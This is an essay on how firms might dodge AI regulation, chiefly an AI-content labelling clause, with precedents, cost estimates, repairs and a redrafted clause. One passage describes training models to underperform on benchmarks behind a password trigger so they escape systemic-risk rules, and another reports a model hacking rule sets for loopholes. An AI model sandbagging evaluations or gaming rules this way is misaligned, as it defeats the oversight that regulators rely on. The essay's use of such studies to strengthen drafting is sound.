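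This resembles the EU's exception for reviewed text. The revised draft uses the word "software" instead of "AI" because Yew and colleagues describe systems in which a model prepares material in advance and ordinary software looks it up later. A financial news site could have a model write 500 sentences with blanks for names and figures, then use a simple program to fill in the blanks every morning. Under the first draft, the site could argue that no AI had generated the articles.

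### Where to look for ways round

Yew and colleagues sort avoision under the AI Act into three tiers by how much of the law a firm escapes. A firm may place its activity outside the law's scope, fit it into an exemption, or move it to a category with lighter duties. The table gives one of their precedents and predictions for each tier.

| Tier | Precedent outside AI | Possible move under the AI Act |
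|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the EU regulated genetically modified organisms, seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which the rules did not cover | Run the system abroad and have a person there turn its output into a decision about somebody in the EU |
| Exemptions | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research | Present commercial development as research, or release a model as "open source" without the parts others need to use it |
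| Categories | Chrysler designed a small 2001 vehicle to count as a "light truck", which faced lighter environmental requirements than a passenger car | Train a model to do badly on the benchmarks that help decide whether it carries systemic risk |

For the last move, they cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models so that a password in the prompt controlled how well the models did on a benchmark. They compare this to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which lowered a car's emissions during tests. The comparison fits poorly with their definition of avoision, because Volkswagen broke the law.

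Yew and colleagues' three criteria for avoision (a move complies with the letter of the rule, defeats its intent and brings a benefit) also help a drafter shorten the list of moves to address. A move that breaks the letter of the rule calls for enforcement, not new wording. A move that leaves the rule's purpose intact, as when a company removes the grading function from a tutoring product, needs no fix. Few firms will bother with a move that brings no benefit. Because Yew and colleagues found little avoision under the Act in practice, their predictions are best treated as suggestions for where to look for it.

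### Asking a model to find loopholes

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, took 32 real sets of rules, such as the US rules on drug patents, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a language model to score well under each set, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model found a loophole, the system added a rule against it, and the model had to find another way.

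The model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, and 91 percent of the strategies it found matched one of those loopholes. Under the drug patent rules, it first found the practices that the US restricted in 2003 and 2013, in that order. It then found others that Congress has only considered restricting.

Some of this may be recall, because the rules and their amendments are public and were probably in the model's training data. On invented rules set in fictional worlds, the trained model found 52 percent of the planted loopholes, while a copy without the extra training found 61 percent when it answered many times. A ministry could therefore get much of the benefit from an ordinary model. It should ask for the best result under the rules, because models often refused when asked for loopholes directly.

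Another language model simulated the consequences of each strategy, so a strategy that worked in the study might fail in court. When the researchers raised the simulated penalties as much as twentyfold, the model searching for loopholes took longer to find its first one but still found most of them. This shows that heavy fines don't stop someone who is looking for a loophole from finding it, not that firms ignore fines. ThePrint reports that the researchers used a relatively weak model because of cost, and that stronger ones may find more loopholes.

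*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 36 US tax schemes, 29 of them from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. Given the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a working scheme in 11 cases and Claude 3.5 in seven. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. These were 2024 models, and current ones probably do much better.

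The models were worse at recognizing schemes that fail. The researchers changed one step in each scheme so that it could not work, and three models from 2025 still judged between 12 and 20 of the 36 altered schemes viable. A drafter who asks a model for ways around a clause should expect a long list with many useless entries, and needs somebody who knows the law to sort it.

Other researchers turn the law into computer code and search the code for loopholes. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) exposed a tax loophole this way in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, but found that language models were not yet good enough at translating statutes into code. *LegalSim* (2025) simulates litigants who look for ways to exploit court procedure, and recommends such tests before new procedures take effect.

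Governments have mostly looked for simpler mistakes. In Estonia, an amendment to the gambling tax left out games of chance, which would have made online casinos effectively tax-free in 2026 and cost about €2 million a month. According to *From Slip-Up to Solution*, the country's former chief information officer, Luukas Ilves, gave the text to Claude and Gemini, and both found the error immediately. Within a day he had built a tool that checks every draft bill, though he admits that some of its "high risk" warnings are pedantic. In March, the European Commission planned to use AI to detect inconsistencies in EU laws, according to Bertuzzi's *EU plans to use AI to improve laws* (2026). A consistency check would not flag the labelling clause, because the clause contradicts neither itself nor any other law.

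To test the second draft, a drafter could describe a publisher with 1,000 unchecked health articles and ask a model for the cheapest lawful way to publish them without labels. Fifty runs would probably produce most of these answers:

| Way round the second draft | Tier | Work per article |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the article from an agency and never ask how it was made | Scope | None |
| Present the article as opinion | Scope | None |
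| Have an employee click "checked" | Exemption | A minute |
| Check the article, then let a model add a summary | Exemption | None beyond the check |
| Have an employee retype the article so that a person "composed" it | Category | 22 minutes, at 40 words a minute for 900 words |

### How strongly cliffs have pulled before

Economists have measured how firms behave near thresholds in older laws. In France, many labor laws began to apply when a firm reached 50 employees. The firm then had to set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, and report every employment contract to the authorities in detail. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined tax records of about 200,000 manufacturing firms. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12 percent had the same number the next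 year, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 employees and 2 percent of firms with 52.

They estimated that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor, but that hiring a 50th employee added only about a fifth of one average salary, or €6,700 a year. The AI Act's €400,000 is 60 times as much, although part of it is a one-time cost.

Under other assumptions about how output grows with firm size, the estimated tax ranges from 0.7 to 5.9 percent. Garicano and colleagues also estimate that the French economy loses 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. This loss includes the burden of the duties on every large firm, so it overstates the harm from firms staying just under the threshold.

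*Why small isn't always beautiful*, the authors' summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, adds that firms just under the line had their staff work longer hours, hired more skilled people and invested more, and that some split into smaller entities. Longer hours really change how a firm works, but a split may be definitional arbitrage, leaving the same people doing the same jobs under two company names.

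A cliff does not always cause obvious crowding. Studies of size thresholds in Italy, Portugal and India found firms growing more slowly just below the line but little crowding there. Garicano and colleagues suggest that overlapping rules, uneven enforcement or poor data may explain why there was so little.

Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that car makers responded even to small steps, adjusting fuel economy ratings precisely so that a model just qualified for better treatment under a US tax on inefficient cars or for a better figure on its fuel economy label. Yew and colleagues also describe a company that imported light trucks into the US as passenger cars to avoid an import tax on trucks, then tore out the rear seats so that the vehicles counted as trucks again under the environmental rules. Both definitions were sensible, but the company met each in turn by altering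 the vehicle.

These precedents involve numbers that a regulator can count, so they are more useful for drafting compute thresholds than for defining words such as "substantially". They also suggest a way to monitor a rule once it applies. If many developers report training runs just under 10^25 FLOPs, or many New York employers give the AI score a weight of exactly one third, the threshold is probably affecting what they do or report.

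The incentive to evade the labelling clause is easier to estimate for one article. Suppose, using invented figures, that a real check takes half an hour and costs €20, a label costs €12 in lost advertising, and the fine is €500 per article. A publisher that obeys the rule will choose the label, so evading the rule can save it at most €12, which is C in the cost formula. Retyping costs about €15 at the same hourly wage, which is more than the label, so the drafter can ignore it. Clicking "checked" without checking costs about 70 cents. It pays as long as the chance of a penalty stays below 2.2 percent, which is the €11.33 net saving divided by €512 (the fine plus the €12).

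### Seven repairs

Each repair changes at least one term in the formula: the cost R of moving to the lighter category, the chance q that the new label fails, the penalty P, or C.

Graded duties reduce C. With C at €400,000, R at €60,000 and P at €1,000,000, moving is profitable while q is below about 24 percent. If the duties instead rise in four steps of €100,000, a firm that moves down one step saves only €100,000, and the break-even value of q falls to about 3.6 percent (€40,000 / €1,100,000).

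The result depends on two assumptions. If one new sentence in the product documentation takes the firm down all four steps, the firm still saves €400,000 and the threshold is 24 percent again. If the fine shrinks with the size of the step, to €250,000, the threshold for a single step rises to about 11 percent. Grading therefore works best where each step requires another real change, as in US copyright, where an author who contributes more can claim more.

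Adding a trigger widens a definition only if the law joins it to the others with "or". Under the AI Act, a model can carry systemic risk because of its training compute or because of its capabilities, so a distilled model below the compute threshold may still count. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed joined compute and cost with "and" for fine-tuned models, so a company could have escaped by staying under either threshold.

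Counting related steps together raises R, because a firm can no longer split one large change into several small ones. But the rule then needs a definition of "related", which firms can also game. *Can we rely on law*, a LessWrong essay, gives an example from US export controls. After the government extended its restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by a listed firm, shell companies appeared in which listed firms held 49.9 percent. The export control agency responded by treating a significant minority stake as a warning sign.

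A default that the claimant must rebut raises q. Colorado's presumption that a score influenced any decision that agrees with it is an example.

Registering exemption claims also raises q, because the regulator no longer has to find the cases itself. The AI Act's database for exempt systems is one example. According to *Can we rely on law*, the UK and the EU also have disclosure rules for new tax arrangements. But a public register can teach other firms how to avoid the rule. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that the US tax authority leaves the workings of abusive schemes out of its public descriptions so that nobody can use them as a guide.

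An anti-circumvention clause covers workarounds that nobody foresaw. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule in tax law, which lets a court recalculate the tax as if an avoidance scheme had not happened. An anti-circumvention clause is weaker if whoever enforces it has to prove what the firm intended, as the screenwriters' guild would have to do under its agreement with the studios.

A regulator that can update its rules can close a gap without new legislation. In 2022, the US restricted exports of AI chips based on how fast they exchange data, and Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall below the limit. The government tightened the rule in 2023, Nvidia produced the H20, and in 2025 the government required a license to export it. Updates also fail when they fix a rule's wording but leave the mechanism behind the exploit intact. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the model often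 kept the same exploit and rephrased it to satisfy each new rule, and it was still finding loopholes after 100 rounds.

| Repair | Main effect | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded duties | Lowers C | Several lines to define and police | Each step is a small cliff, and car makers gamed small steps |
| Several triggers joined by "or" | Raises R | More measurements for everyone | Catches some harmless cases |
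| Counting related steps together | Raises R | Records across time and companies | "Related" becomes the new boundary |
| Default that the claimant must rebut | Raises q | Record-keeping by honest firms | An innocent firm without records loses |
| Registered exemption claims | Raises q | A filing for every claim | Useless if nobody reads the register |
| Anti-circumvention clause | Raises q | Lawsuits | Firms cannot know in advance what it covers |
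| Power to update | Shortens the time a dodge works | Staff who watch the market | Firms cannot plan around rules that keep changing |

Several repairs can work together, but their combined burden falls on everyone the rule covers, including the many who never meant to dodge it. A drafter should add a repair only where the estimate shows that a workaround would be worth the effort to the people using it.

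### Rules, standards and the burden on small firms

Most of these repairs are rules, which settle in advance what the law requires. An anti-circumvention clause is a standard, which leaves a court or regulator to decide after someone has acted. In 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow analyzed the choice as a question of cost, with rules being more expensive to write but cheaper to apply. Suppose a rule costs €500,000 to write and €50 to apply to each case, while a standard costs €50,000 to write and €2,000 per case. The rule is cheaper overall if there are more than about 230 cases.

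The ordinary duty to label articles should be a rule because publishers put out millions of them. A standard is better suited to an unusual arrangement that one publisher invents, which may come up only once. The tax scholar David Weisbach has defended standards against tax shelters on similar grounds, because tax planners seek out rare transactions that rule writers did not consider.

*Can we rely on law* mentions a dissenting view that rules are no more predictable than standards in practice. It also argues that AI upsets the usual division of labor. If good legal advice becomes nearly free, a thousand publishers can each invent their own arrangement. In the example above, judging them all under the standard would cost €2 million, and the publishers could carry on in the meantime.

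Vague tests are also harder on small publishers. Suppose a lawyer charges €5,000 for an opinion on whether a publisher's process complies. A company with 10,000 articles would pay 50 cents per article. A charity with 50 health leaflets would pay €100 per leaflet, and might stop using a translation tool that it could lawfully use. This loss is hard to measure because there is no record of the leaflets a charity decided not to translate.

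An exemption for small publishers would solve the charity's problem but create a new size threshold, and the French figures suggest that some publishers would stay just below it or split in two. A better answer is to add a safe harbor, a short list of concrete steps that protect anyone who takes them. The vague clause would then matter only to publishers who choose another route, as a large company that can afford a lawyer may do.

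### The clause after repair

The cheap ways round the second draft were the sham check, the late summary, the agency and the label "opinion". A third draft deals with each of them:

1. A publisher must label every passage that makes factual claims about health, money or public affairs if software composed the passage, unless a named person has checked the claims against their sources.
2. Composing includes summarizing, translating, expanding and rewriting. It does not include correcting spelling, grammar or layout.
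3. All changes before publication count together, whoever made them. If software composes a new passage after the check, that passage needs its own check.
4. The publisher must keep the draft, the published text and a list of the sources checked for two years. If it cannot produce them, or the named person cannot explain the check, the passage counts as unchecked.
5. A publisher that buys text must get a written statement from the supplier about whether software composed any of it.
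6. If a publisher uses an arrangement that leaves readers with unchecked claims and has no substantial purpose except to avoid a label, the passage counts as unchecked. This paragraph never applies to claims that a named person has checked.
7. The regulator may change paragraph 2 with six months' notice.

The first paragraph sets a graded duty, so a publisher that leaves one passage unchecked has to label only that passage. The duty applies to factual claims wherever they appear, so a publisher can't avoid it by calling an article opinion. The label is still required only when software is used and the check is missing. A publisher can therefore avoid it by having a person write an unchecked article, a gap the draft accepts in order to leave human authors alone. The draft has no register because nobody would read a million entries about health articles.

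The fourth paragraph matters most because it makes sham checks easier to prove. Suppose that under the second draft an inspector could prove a sham check in one case out of five. To bring the chance of a penalty up to 2.2 percent, the regulator would have to inspect 11 percent of articles, or about 110 a year from a publisher that produces 1,000. If the default and the interview raise the success rate to nine in ten, about 25 inspections a year are enough.

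The list of sources is the weakest point on the second test. A model can produce a convincing list in seconds, so the list alone makes a check no harder to fake. The paragraph therefore also requires the named person to explain the check. An inspector could pick three claims from an article and ask where each came from. A busy editor who did the check may still forget, so the inspector should let them look at their notes.

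A publisher might also have the model write vaguer claims, because these are quicker to check. "The dose is 5 ml" could become "many parents give 5 ml", which is still a factual claim, but a glance at a parents' forum might seem to confirm it. The drafter could require the checker to confirm what a reader would take the passage to mean. But small publishers would find this standard harder to apply, so it may be wiser to wait and see whether the problem appears.

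The easiest remaining way around the rule is to state that a person wrote an article when a model did. The publisher would then have nothing to keep under paragraph 4, and a detector could suggest that the statement was false but not prove it. Lawmakers could require drafts of every article, even those people write themselves, but this would put the most paperwork on the authors the rule was meant to leave alone. It seems better to stop redrafting here, because a publisher that makes such a statement is lying about a fact, which is evasion. A regulator can investigate using tool logs and evidence from former employees, and can fine the publisher for the false statement.
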